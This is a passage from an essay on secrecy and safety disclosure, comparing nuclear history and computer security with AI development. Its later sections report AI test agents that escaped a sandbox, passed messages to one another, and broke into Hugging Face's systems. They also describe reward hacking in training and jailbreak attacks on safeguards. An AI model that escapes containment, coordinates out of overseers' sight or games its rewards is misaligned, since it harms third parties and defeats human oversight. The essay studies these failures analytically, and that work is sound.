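This weakens Weart's claim without refuting it. Fermi's figure for carbon's absorption was 3.0 millibarns, the same value Werner Heisenberg had predicted for the German army in 1939. Bothe got 7.5. If the Germans had seen Fermi's figure in 1940, they would have had good reason to suspect impurities and could have started looking for purer graphite while the army was still interested, though they might not have found any. Fermi's figure was also partly luck, since a repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9.

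The Germans' own secrecy may have hurt them. The army passed reports only to people it thought needed to know, and Park and colleagues say Bothe, who had tested the graphite, apparently never learned directly of Hanle's discovery about it.

Other secrets from 1940 leaked or turned out to be easy to guess. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor would make the element later called plutonium, which could be used in a bomb. In June, two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the process because they hadn't seen the connection to a bomb. In July, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the German army that a reactor could produce a new explosive. The lack of published papers was also a clue that secret work was under way. According to Linda Hall Library, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals in 1942, found that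 nobody had published on fission for two years, and wrote to Stalin that other countries must be working on a bomb. Soviet spies had already reported on the British project, so his letter wasn't Stalin's only warning.

Conditions in 1940 were unusually good for keeping a secret. Few laboratories could repeat the carbon measurement, which took four tons of graphite. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office, and by June the fall of France had persuaded most of the doubters. Even so, it isn't clear that the secrecy made a difference. The physicists could not have known at the time whether it would, and delaying a few papers was a small sacrifice if there was any real chance of slowing a German bomb.

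### Chernobyl

On the night of 26 April 1986, engineers at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine that was still spinning could drive the cooling pumps if the plant lost outside power. This precaution was meant to cover the time, up to about a minute, that the emergency generators would take to start. Earlier tests had given unsatisfactory results, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

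The reactor's power fell much too low during the preparations. The operators raised almost all the control rods, which absorb neutrons, but could only bring the power back to 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700. They went ahead anyway. Then somebody pressed the emergency shutdown button, which sends all the rods back into the reactor.

Each rod had a length of graphite hanging below it, with water underneath. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the reactor. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so for the first few seconds the shutdown system could increase the power in the lower part of the reactor. The rods needed about 18 seconds to go all the way in, and the reactor exploded well before that. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992) says that nobody knows for certain what started the power surge, but that the rods were probably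 a decisive factor.

Engineers had discovered the effect in late 1983, when they started up a reactor of the same type at Ignalina in Lithuania. According to a Soviet commission whose findings the IAEA reprinted, they saw it again that winter in the new reactor at Chernobyl that later exploded. The project's scientific manager warned that it was extremely dangerous. The chief designer told the other plants with such reactors about the effect, promised to change the design, and recommended a limit on how many control rods operators could fully raise. But he never changed the design, and the plants never adopted the limit. Apparently, many people believed the effect would matter only in conditions that could never occur.

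Secrecy alone can't explain the failure to fix the rods, because plenty of insiders knew about them and did nothing. The secrecy about a 1975 accident near Leningrad is a clearer example of harm. The accident damaged the first reactor of this type and released radioactive material. The official explanation was a manufacturing fault in one fuel channel. The members of a government commission understood that the design was to blame, but the people running the other reactors never heard this. The staff at Chernobyl did not know what had caused the accident, or that raising too many rods could make their own reactor unstable.

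Secrecy continued after the explosion. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the operators and said nothing about the rods, and the IAEA's advisers found their account plausible. But when foreign analysts tried to reproduce the power surge from the Soviet data, some found that the known causes weren't enough to explain it and suggested the rods as another. Soviet experts admitted the effect in 1987. Working from patchy data, outsiders had taken about a year to find a flaw that insiders had left unfixed for more than two years. INSAG-7 moved much of the blame from the operators to the design, though it still called some of the operators' decisions ill judged. It listed poor exchange of safety information and a weak safety culture among the causes, and concluded that a proper independent review would surely have exposed the faults.

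Publishing the flaw would have created little risk, because an attacker would have needed control of the reactor to exploit it. The secrecy mainly protected the reputation of the design and its makers. After the accident, engineers changed the rods and fitted a system that could shut the reactor down in 2.5 seconds. People had proposed improvements of this kind years before.

### Public designs and secret keys

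Flaws in computer systems are different because attackers can use them from anywhere. Yet cryptographers have distrusted secrecy since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers. The best known, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, says that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army that loses a key can change it in minutes, but if its security depends on keeping a machine's design secret and the enemy captures one, it has to replace them all.

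The Dutch chip maker NXP ignored the principle in its Mifare Classic chip, which passengers used to pay fares in London and the Netherlands. The chip relied on a secret cipher. In 2007 researchers sliced open a chip, photographed its circuits under a microscope and worked out much of the cipher, which turned out to be weak. Hundreds of millions of the chips were in use by 2008, when a team at Radboud University in Nijmegen prepared to publish a full attack and NXP went to court to stop them. The judge refused because he thought any damage would come from NXP's decision to sell a flawed chip.

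Kerckhoffs's principle allows a design to be kept secret. Intelligence agencies keep some of their ciphers secret as an extra layer, which is sensible if the cipher would be strong even if it were public. But secrecy can keep away the experts who would have found a flaw, so someone who won't report it may find it first.

Coordinated disclosure is the usual compromise for flaws in products people already use. The person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero normally gives makers 90 days. The deadline matters because a maker who can keep a flaw secret indefinitely has little reason to hurry. Ninety days would have been too short to rebuild the control rods in every Soviet reactor, but long enough to limit how many rods operators could raise.

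The arrangement works less well when many companies need to know. Researchers told processor makers about Spectre and a related flaw in June 2017 and planned to publish on 9 January 2018. Journalists noticed odd changes to the Linux operating system and worked out that something was wrong, so the companies published six days early. Intel hadn't told US government cybersecurity officials, and many smaller software makers learned about the flaws only when they became public.

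Publication also doesn't protect people who never install the fix. Microsoft fixed the flaw behind the WannaCry ransomware in March 2017, two months before the outbreak, but many hospitals and companies hadn't updated their computers. The NSA had reportedly known about the flaw for more than five years. It kept the flaw secret to use it for spying, and told Microsoft only after someone had stolen its tools. If it had told Microsoft earlier, far more computers would have had the fix in time.

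### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it worried that people would use it to write fake news and spam or to impersonate others. It released a small version immediately, two larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Between releases OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and worked with outside researchers on detecting machine-written text.

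OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model didn't keep the technology from anyone determined to have it. In August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates released their own copy, built with about $50,000 of computing. In November OpenAI said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Critics took this as proof that the fear was exaggerated and the caution was good publicity. OpenAI's supporters replied that the company had been practising for more dangerous models. Both views could be right. People did later publish large amounts of machine-written spam, but they used much better models than GPT-2.

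OpenAI offered the next version, GPT-3, only as an online service in 2020, which let it cut off abusers and charge for access. When it announced GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered, and a company that profits from secrecy can easily convince itself that secrecy protects the public.

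In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, argued that AI researchers had borrowed their views on publication from computer security, where openness often favours defenders, without checking that the same reasons applied to AI. To decide whether to publish, they proposed asking whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and could use it, and whether defenders could use it to make a fix that reaches the people at risk.

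Suppose attackers would discover a technique on their own in a year. If it exploits a bug that programmers can fix in a month, publishing today exposes people for a month and then protects them. Keeping quiet leaves them exposed from next year until somebody notices the attacks. But if the technique exploits people's readiness to believe a well-written message, there may be no repair, in which case publishing only gives attackers an extra year.

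By this test, the case for holding back GPT-2 was reasonable because readers' gullibility can't be patched like a software flaw, but weak because the model could be copied for $50,000. The test is harder to apply to basic research, since even the researchers may not know what others will do with a result.

### Research that stays inside

MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, went much further than OpenAI. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced that it would keep new results private by default and publish a result only after deciding it was safe to release. MIRI was trying to understand intelligent systems well enough to make them safe, and feared that the same understanding would help others build dangerous ones sooner. Soares also expected researchers to think more freely if they didn't have to worry about whether each new idea was safe to share.

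In December 2020 MIRI reported that this line of research had largely failed, meaning that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Secrecy may not have been the cause, since the problem was very hard and researchers who publish everything also fail. But outsiders couldn't point out mistakes in work they hadn't seen, and most of them still can't learn from it. Donors had to judge MIRI by its reputation and its own reports. The secrecy may have been worth these drawbacks if the work contained dangerous insights, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

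MIRI could have shown its results to a few outside experts who agreed to keep them private, as Breit's committee did with papers on fission. This wouldn't have satisfied everyone, but it would have given MIRI some criticism from people who hadn't chosen to work there.

### Disclosing AI incidents

An AI company that reports an accident usually gives attackers less help than one that publishes a new technique, and gives other developers a chance to avoid the same mistake. It also risks embarrassment, lawsuits and new regulation, so it may prefer to delay the report.

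Outsiders often can't tell how long a company has waited to disclose an incident. According to the dates in OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), Hugging Face announced a break-in in July 2026, three days after it ended and four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Anadolu Agency reported the same month that Anthropic had disclosed break-ins at three organisations during tests dating back to April. A gap of up to three months may mean that a company hid an incident or that it didn't notice it. Not noticing would be a different and in some ways more worrying failure. Companies could make this easier to judge by always saying when the incident happened, when they discovered it and when they told the people affected.

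A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report certain critical incidents within 15 days of discovering them. The reports go to a state office, not the public, so other developers may not learn much from them.

James Mickens, a Harvard professor who in 2014 mocked researchers for worrying about exotic attacks, now works on stopping AI models from escaping their sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where companies test them. In *When AI goes rogue*, an August 2026 interview with the Harvard Gazette, he said that as recently as the year before, some people had dismissed such work as guarding against science fiction. He praised OpenAI and Anthropic for publishing reports of escapes when they could have kept quiet, but pointed out that the public can't know whether similar incidents had already happened a hundred times that year. Some of his colleagues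 suspected that the companies had hidden earlier escapes and were revealing these to show off how capable their models had become.

That suspicion may be unfair, but a company that chooses which incidents to reveal can't easily disprove it. A short list of published incidents is weak evidence of safety, like the clean logs of companies using donotreply.com, except that someone may have noticed other incidents and said nothing.

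Mickens accepted that OpenAI might not want to publish a detailed description of its sandbox, but he cited the security principle that "sunlight disinfects", because more people look for a system's problems when its design is public. Secrecy is also a poor defence against an AI agent inside the sandbox, because the agent can probe it directly.

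## Do lessons from reactors and computer security carry over to AI?

An AI agent that probes its sandbox behaves much like the intruders security engineers are used to. But an AI company trains its own models, so it has some influence over what they try to do, which security engineers don't have over intruders. Critics of the security mindset think this makes training an AI a different problem from keeping intruders out. People also disagree about how much AI developers can borrow from nuclear power and other kinds of engineering.

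### Does training fight back?

In early 2023 Yudkowsky argued on the podcast Bankless that AI would almost certainly end humanity. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance at around 5%, answered him point by point in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023).

Pope thinks computer security is an unusual field. He argues that most people find the security mindset counterintuitive, and that far more of them would have had to learn it if it were useful in many fields. Nobody, he says, recommends it for raising children, which he considers the closest parallel to giving an AI good values.

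He also argues that neural networks tolerate changes that would break ordinary software or a rocket. Engineers can swap two neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance. They can train copies of a model on different tasks, then add the changes together to get one model that is good at all of them. Doubling a model's size usually does no harm, whereas doubling only the size of a rocket's fuel tank could make the rocket explode. One reader objected that truly random changes would ruin a neural network too, and that rockets probably have plenty of interchangeable parts. Good behaviour may also be more fragile than ability, since training a model on something as narrow as insecure code can make it misbehave in other areas.

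Pope's main argument is that training has no opponent. A security filter that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers will switch to the ones that work. But a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time will keep doing so, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors, doesn't adapt to defeat the method. Pope therefore calls such a method very close to a full solution.

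How closely the lessons from reactors and computer security apply to AI depends on what a failure would do. If each training run has a 1% chance of producing a dangerous model, 50 runs have about a 40% chance of producing at least one, and every copy of that model will have the same fault.

Pope accepts that users attack finished models, but points out that ChatGPT wasn't trying to jailbreak itself (get round its own restrictions). He also doesn't think an AI must resist every possible attack. He argues that enough pain or exhaustion could make anyone behave badly, but decent people try to avoid such situations, and an AI could do the same. His description was fair for chatbots in 2023 but fits newer agents less well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during one of OpenAI's own tests, not for a hostile user.

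### What a hard search finds

The usual reply to Pope is that a system can cause the same trouble as an attacker without anyone intending harm. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an entry on a website for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the AI material, gives the example of AIXI. AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an agent that does whatever will bring it the most reward. Hutter imagined that AIXI's makers would control the reward, but his student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more by taking control of it from them. AIXI could do this without malice or malfunction, because Hutter defined it to get the most reward.

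Suppose a program has a billion possible plans, and 1,000 of them get the highest scores only because of a flaw in the scoring. If the program examines 100 plans at random and picks the best, it has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a flawed one. If it examines 10 million, it will come across about ten flawed plans and almost certainly pick one of them. The larger search finds flawed plans even though they are just as rare, as the attacker in Yudkowsky's dialogue finds the rare bad input.

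According to Arbital, a bridge engineer needs to find one design that stands up, while a security engineer needs to find one that withstands every attack an opponent can think of. Similarly, for an AI that searches hard, every plan it might rate highest must be acceptable. Arbital therefore argues that developers should fix even exotic flaws. If NASA found that a space probe's software would crash when seven planets lined up, Arbital says, the agency would fix the bug without asking how likely the alignment was.

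This argument is strong for a system that searches for the highest score, but Pope doubts that training usually produces one. He compares language models to water, which flows downhill but doesn't dig to get lower. They predict text, but he sees no sign that they want the text to be predictable.

A commenter on Arbital's entry distinguished two worries. Developers may train a system to pursue a goal and regret it when the system succeeds, or the training may produce a system that pursues some other goal. The commenter thought it sensible to assume that a system built to maximise something might do so very well, but much more speculative to assume that any impressive training run might produce a hostile superintelligence. The reply was that evolution did something similar when it selected people for leaving descendants, since most people have no particular wish to leave as many as possible.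 A system with the wrong goal might also pretend to have the right one, and its developers would then face something like an enemy code.

Pope thinks evolution is a poor comparison for AI training. Evolution could only shape the genes that set up a person's ability to learn, whereas AI developers directly adjust what a network has learned and can penalise bad behaviour whenever they see it. This advantage helps less if a model behaves well only while people are watching.

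The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Pope accepts that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, and that the security mindset would then be appropriate. He also wants to avoid creating hostile systems in the first place, and Arbital likewise says the first line of defence should be an AI that doesn't want to hurt anybody, with physical barriers only as a backup.

They disagree about how hard that is. In the comments on his post, Pope said that large language models had already made it much easier to communicate what people mean. One reader agreed that the training process isn't trying to trick anyone, but replied that most choices of training data and objective wouldn't produce an aligned AI, so developers would need the security mindset to choose well. Comparisons with burglars and children can't settle this, but experiments on trained models can help.

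### Engineering for a single attempt

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, thought AI safety should borrow from ordinary engineering. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that people worried about human extinction had made one of the dumbest mistakes ever by rejecting other fields' safety practices. In 2022 he called for a specification hundreds of pages long that would set required behaviours and acceptable error rates for different uses of AI.

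Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, replied in February 2026 in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* From 2015 to 2021 he had worked as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. He didn't work on those projects himself, but he saw what they required:

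- a specification that says exactly what the device must do in every situation that matters, such as take a measurement every so many milliseconds with no more than a certain error
- a known environment, including the temperatures, vibrations and attackers the device must withstand
- a detailed understanding of how it works, so that engineers can predict its performance from the properties of its parts
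- tests that produce plenty of measurements to compare with those predictions, since a simple pass can hide a surprise
- careful assembly and inspection, by an organisation that investigates near misses

His colleagues couldn't test their instrument in the Sun's atmosphere, but it worked the first time it got there.

Byrnes then imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can found and run a company as well as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written a specification for running a modern cloud computing business because no such business existed. An AGI like this would be valuable largely because nobody could tell it in advance what to do. Nobody knows what environment it would work in, and nobody understands such systems well enough to predict their behaviour.

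Byrnes thinks the old rules still apply to AI, as the minimum for getting something to work the first time in a new situation. If AGIs ever have a chance to take power irreversibly, their makers will get no second attempt. He thinks the companies racing to build AGI are the ones to criticise for ignoring good engineering practice.

Byrnes also considers two objections. One is that a specification need only list what an AGI must not do, such as break the law. He replies that an AGI that follows only the letter of the rules will find loopholes however long the list is, while an AGI that follows their spirit needs only one rule, "Don't do bad things." I think he dismisses long specifications too quickly, because well-meaning people often disagree about what counts as bad, and a written rule lets outsiders check what a company intended. As one commenter pointed out, AI companies already write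 long documents about how their models should answer requests for medical advice or help with a bioweapon.

The other objection is that AI will improve gradually, so developers can learn by trial and error. Byrnes compares this to testing whether a nuclear bomb will ignite the atmosphere by exploding one a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, and so on. The small tests would be little evidence about the full-size bomb without a theory of how the danger grows with a bomb's power. Konopinski and Teller had such a theory, but no one yet has an equivalent for AGI.

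### Can narrow tasks be made reliable?

Another commenter thought engineers should aim for reliability in much narrower tasks, such as making a single answer from a language model resist certain kinds of hacking 99.99% of the time. This wouldn't solve every problem with AI, just as car engineering doesn't solve every problem with traffic.

Byrnes replied that this was like designing a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour. The car might work 99.99% of the time there but almost never at high speed in cold rain. He accepted that developers can make language models reliable at a particular task in familiar conditions. Staying reliable when conditions change is harder, and he pointed out that after years of work nobody had made a model that users couldn't jailbreak.

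Even in familiar conditions, small error rates add up. If an agent gets each step right 99.99% of the time and takes 10,000 steps, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%.

An AI's mistakes may be acceptable if something catches them. An AI that writes mathematical proofs can be useful even if many of them are wrong, because a separate program can check them. Some commenters proposed controls simple enough for ordinary engineering, such as a switch that cuts the power to a data centre and isn't connected to any network. Such a switch could be very reliable, but somebody has to know when to use it, and it won't stop copies of the AI running elsewhere.

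One commenter suggested that if 99.9% of AI systems in a data centre behaved well, they could police the other 0.1%. But copies of one model have the same training, so they may all misbehave together.

A commenter who had worked on large cloud systems said that after about 99.9% reliability, each further improvement costs far more than the last. To make these improvements, engineers also leave out features that are too complicated to prove correct, and companies will be reluctant to give up those features if customers want them.

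### What transfers from nuclear power?

In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. One began its detonation sequence. The break-up and the fall defeated three of its four safety mechanisms, leaving only a low-voltage switch to prevent an explosion. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) uses the accident to argue that AI developers need several layers of protection. The accident also shows how one event can defeat most of the layers at once.

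They recommend three principles from nuclear power: layers of defence should be independent, differ in design and have backups. But they think many of the industry's specific methods don't suit AI well.

| | Nuclear plants | AI systems | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, varied layers | One flood shouldn't stop every generator | One trick shouldn't beat every safeguard | Yes |
| Spare copies | Two pumps seldom wear out together | A copied program has the same bug | Only partly |
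| Types of accident | A few, mostly leading to a melted core and then a release of radioactive material | Many, from bad advice to theft and sabotage | Mostly not |
| Failure rates of parts | Engineers have decades of records | Nobody has reliable rates for safeguards | No |
| A safe state | Shut down and keep cooling | Switch off, if people still control every copy | Only partly |
| Pace of change | Slow, with few designs | Fast, with many designs | No |

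Probabilistic risk assessment is very hard to do for AI without failure rates. Pumps fail at about the same rate from year to year, but software fails whenever it meets conditions that expose a flaw. A developer can count how many known attacks get past a filter, but can't infer from that count how often new ones will.

Ee and colleagues consider cybersecurity a closer model, because its systems also change quickly and face determined opponents. They suggest that developers check their defences by listing the jobs a safe organisation must do, going through each stage of development, and cataloguing attackers' techniques. The list of jobs is probably the most useful for failures nobody has thought of. Good access controls and monitoring can help against an unfamiliar attack, while a catalogue covers only techniques that somebody has seen or imagined.

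*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) draws a different lesson from nuclear history. It argues that engineers learned from disasters such as Chernobyl not to rely on safety devices added to an unsafe design, and that developers should likewise build good values into a model from the beginning of training instead of adding them at the end.

That may be good advice, but the history is more mixed. As early as the 1950s, engineers built research reactors whose power drops by itself when the fuel gets too hot. The containment at Three Mile Island was a separate safety device, and it worked. Reactor designers also know which physical properties make a reactor stable, while nobody knows with similar confidence how to train a model so that its good behaviour will last.

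### How safe is safe enough?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals to regulate AI within individual countries, and finds their authors fairly optimistic about adapting methods from nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Khlaaf and Myers West object to how AI companies have adapted these methods. They say no public body has decided how much risk from AI is acceptable, so companies have set their own limits, which are looser and vaguer than those for nuclear plants and other safety-critical systems.

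Khlaaf and Myers West's examples of proper limits include safety integrity levels, which engineers use to specify how reliable a protective system must be. A level 1 system may fail between one in 100 and one in ten of the times it is needed, and a level 4 system no more than one in 10,000. By contrast, they point to proposed safety claims that an AI model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", which include no probability and no definition of a catastrophe.

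A filter that missed one dangerous request in 100 would only just reach level 2. To show with 95% confidence that a filter met level 4, testers would need to try about 30,000 dangerous requests without a miss. Those requests would also have to resemble the ones the filter will face in use, and attackers keep inventing new ones.

Khlaaf and Myers West also say that nobody can judge whether a system is safe without knowing its use. Aviation authorities approve particular aircraft designs, not vehicles in general. They write mainly about military AI and regard talk of extinction as speculative, whereas extinction is what worries Byrnes most. Yet all three conclude that AI companies fall well short of normal engineering standards. A numerical limit would be easier to apply to a specific use than to the failures Byrnes has in mind, for which nobody can calculate a probability.

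Some AI companies have adopted the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think it can work for AI, but complain that AI researchers mostly use it at the end of development to argue that tests have found nothing dangerous. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. An AI safety case should likewise cover decisions made before and during training, such as whether to use a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

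Starting earlier would give developers more chances to remove a danger, but they wouldn't know how to estimate one they don't understand. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists as unresolved the question of when safety cases are suitable for hard-to-model risks.

### Nine thousand papers on fooling image classifiers

AI researchers have already spent a decade on one security problem, with discouraging results. In his 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini recalls that about ten years earlier, researchers found that tiny changes to a picture could make an image classifier mislabel it. In his example, a model correctly labels a photo as a tabby cat with 88% confidence, but after changes too small for a person to notice, it labels the photo as guacamole with 99% confidence.

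The attack uses the same mathematics as training. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors, while an attacker keeps those numbers fixed and adjusts the picture to increase the errors. Researchers can use the same method as a fairly simple way to test a defence. They have no such method for ordinary software, where people must hunt for many of the bugs themselves.

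Even so, researchers published many defences that didn't work. Carlini showed this with a defence presented at a leading security conference. The defended model was right on about 92% of ordinary pictures, and its accuracy appeared to rise to 100% under the paper's own attack. An attack should lower accuracy, so Carlini reversed this one's direction by changing one character of the code, and the model's accuracy fell to 5%.

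The best defences against attempts to fool classifiers improved for a while, but progress levelled off after 2020. By Carlini's count, researchers had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress. They had learned how to test defences properly, but classifiers were still far easier to fool than people.

Carlini expected language models to be harder to protect than image classifiers in some ways. It is easy to define a wrong label for an image, but nobody has a formula that identifies every answer that would help somebody build a bomb. Text might be easier to defend than images because it offers an attacker fewer small changes to try. But Carlini said he could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, and he didn't think anyone could do the same for a language model. In October 2025 he and others reported breaking 12 recent defences for language models,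 most with a success rate above 90%.

Carlini thinks attacks are informative even if the only worry is accidents. If a determined attacker can't make a model deceive its users, the model is unlikely to start doing so by chance. But a model that an attacker can fool may still work well for everybody else. For example, an attacker can add a pattern to a photo of a cat that makes a classifier label it as guacamole, and an ordinary photo is unlikely to contain that exact pattern.

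He advised AI safety researchers to choose problems they can solve without first making models immune to every attack. Pope would probably agree, since he thinks such immunity is neither possible nor necessary. A company following this advice could let a model read emails from strangers and draft replies, but not send the replies or open other files. An attacker might still fool the model, but couldn't use it to send out the company's secrets unless an employee approved the message.

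## What did AI laboratories guard against, and what got through?

AI companies had been guarding against unproven dangers for more than a year when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Most of those precautions were against people who might misuse or steal a model, and far fewer were against what a model might do during the companies' own tests.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

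In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models had, although Anthropic didn't know whether the model needed them. The protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), were meant to stop the model from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They were also meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief could run the model without safeguards.

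Anthropic used a narrow threat model. It designed its filters to block long, detailed help with a weapon, but not single facts that anyone can look up or every trick that might produce one forbidden answer. Some of the security measures, though, worked without anyone predicting how a thief would get in. For example, Anthropic began to limit how fast data could leave the computers holding its models' weights. If the weights filled one terabyte and data could leave at one megabyte a second, copying them would take more than 11 days, which would give the company time to notice.

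Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need the protections, but the company began preparing them then because it expected that a later model soon might.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI rated it "High" for biology and chemistry, the rating for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, while admitting that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do so. Fortune (2025) reported that Boaz Barak, a researcher at the company, thought releasing the model without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The model refused suspicious requests, and experts reviewed the ones that automatic systems flagged. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a group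 that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, recommended the decision as an example for other developers.

### The "cannot rule out" standard

Both companies acted because they couldn't rule the danger out. Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger protections unless the company had established that a model was far enough below a dangerous level of ability. Under such a rule, the people who think a model is safe have to provide the evidence.

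Suppose tests on ten models are inconclusive, and two of the models are dangerous. A company that waits for proof of danger releases all ten without added safeguards. A company that adds safeguards unless it can rule out danger adds them to all ten, including the eight that don't need them. If the safeguards work, the second policy is better when the harm from one unprotected dangerous model would be more than five times the cost of protecting one model.

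Herley's complaint about security advice applies here too, since nobody can prove that a model is harmless. Companies still decide that some safeguards are unnecessary, as Anthropic did when it concluded that Sonnet 3.7 didn't need ASL-3 and Opus 4 didn't need ASL-4. But a company applying the rule also decides how far below the threshold is far enough, so an outsider can't easily tell whether it has judged this carefully.

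Later evidence hasn't shown whether the biology precautions were necessary. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating when it released the model in August 2025, and again said that it had no definitive evidence. Anthropic kept ASL-3 for later models such as Claude Opus 4.5, which shows that it was still worried but not that Opus 4 had been dangerous. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Four of the 77 people who could use AI models completed all the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. This is mildly reassuring about the models of that time, but so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

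The third decision concerned hacking. In August 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets these ratings, a High model could make existing ways of causing severe harm worse, while a Critical model could create new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI began monitoring every use of the model with tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first Critical model. By acting on a suspicion it later judged correct, OpenAI avoided more than three weeks of work on the model under weaker rules.

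The framework was less demanding about models acting on their own. When OpenAI revised it in April 2025, it decided to track only risks that met several tests, including plausibility. Biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself qualified. OpenAI left a model's ability to act alone for long periods, or to undermine its own safeguards, as research topics that didn't trigger particular protections. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review published shortly after the product of that name came out, pointed out that OpenAI had said nothing about the risk of misalignment. It also criticised OpenAI's security standard as so vague that outsiders could hardly show the company had failed to meet it.

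### How a test became a break-in

The evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack measured how well models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI turned off the safeguards it puts on released products, because refusals would have hidden how well the models could hack. It relied on a sandbox to keep the models off the internet. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the monitors that look for misbehaviour weren't running during the evaluation.

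Some agents targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of answers to their tasks. They escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems by combining several weaknesses, including previously unknown software flaws and leaked credentials, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, la California fa causa* reports that almost 700 agents took part. Hugging Face said that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed related to the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

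OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. The dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue |
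| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | Took the service offline and began fixing the flaws it knew about |
| 7 July | | Restarted hacking evaluations |
| 8–9 July | Agents reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led staff to the agents' activity | Stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face |

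OpenAI mainly assumed that the sandbox would contain a model whose other safeguards were off. It also assumed that separate runs would stay separate, but agents had been leaving each other messages since May. Incident responders didn't grasp the importance of those messages in early July, so they repaired a damaged service without realising that they were dealing with a group of agents. Similarly, before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer's memo about a stuck valve never led to new instructions for the operators who needed them.

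OpenAI attributes the break-in to a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, long persistence, and messages from other agents that led the agents astray. But its own chronology shows all three in May, when agents in training were given files they couldn't reach, persisted, and used one another's messages to get online. The combination was therefore less rare than OpenAI suggests, and training may have made it more likely. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* stresses that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. In one case, an agent assigned to rebuild a program found a way to copy the original and received a reward for the copy.

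### Anthropic and the UK institute

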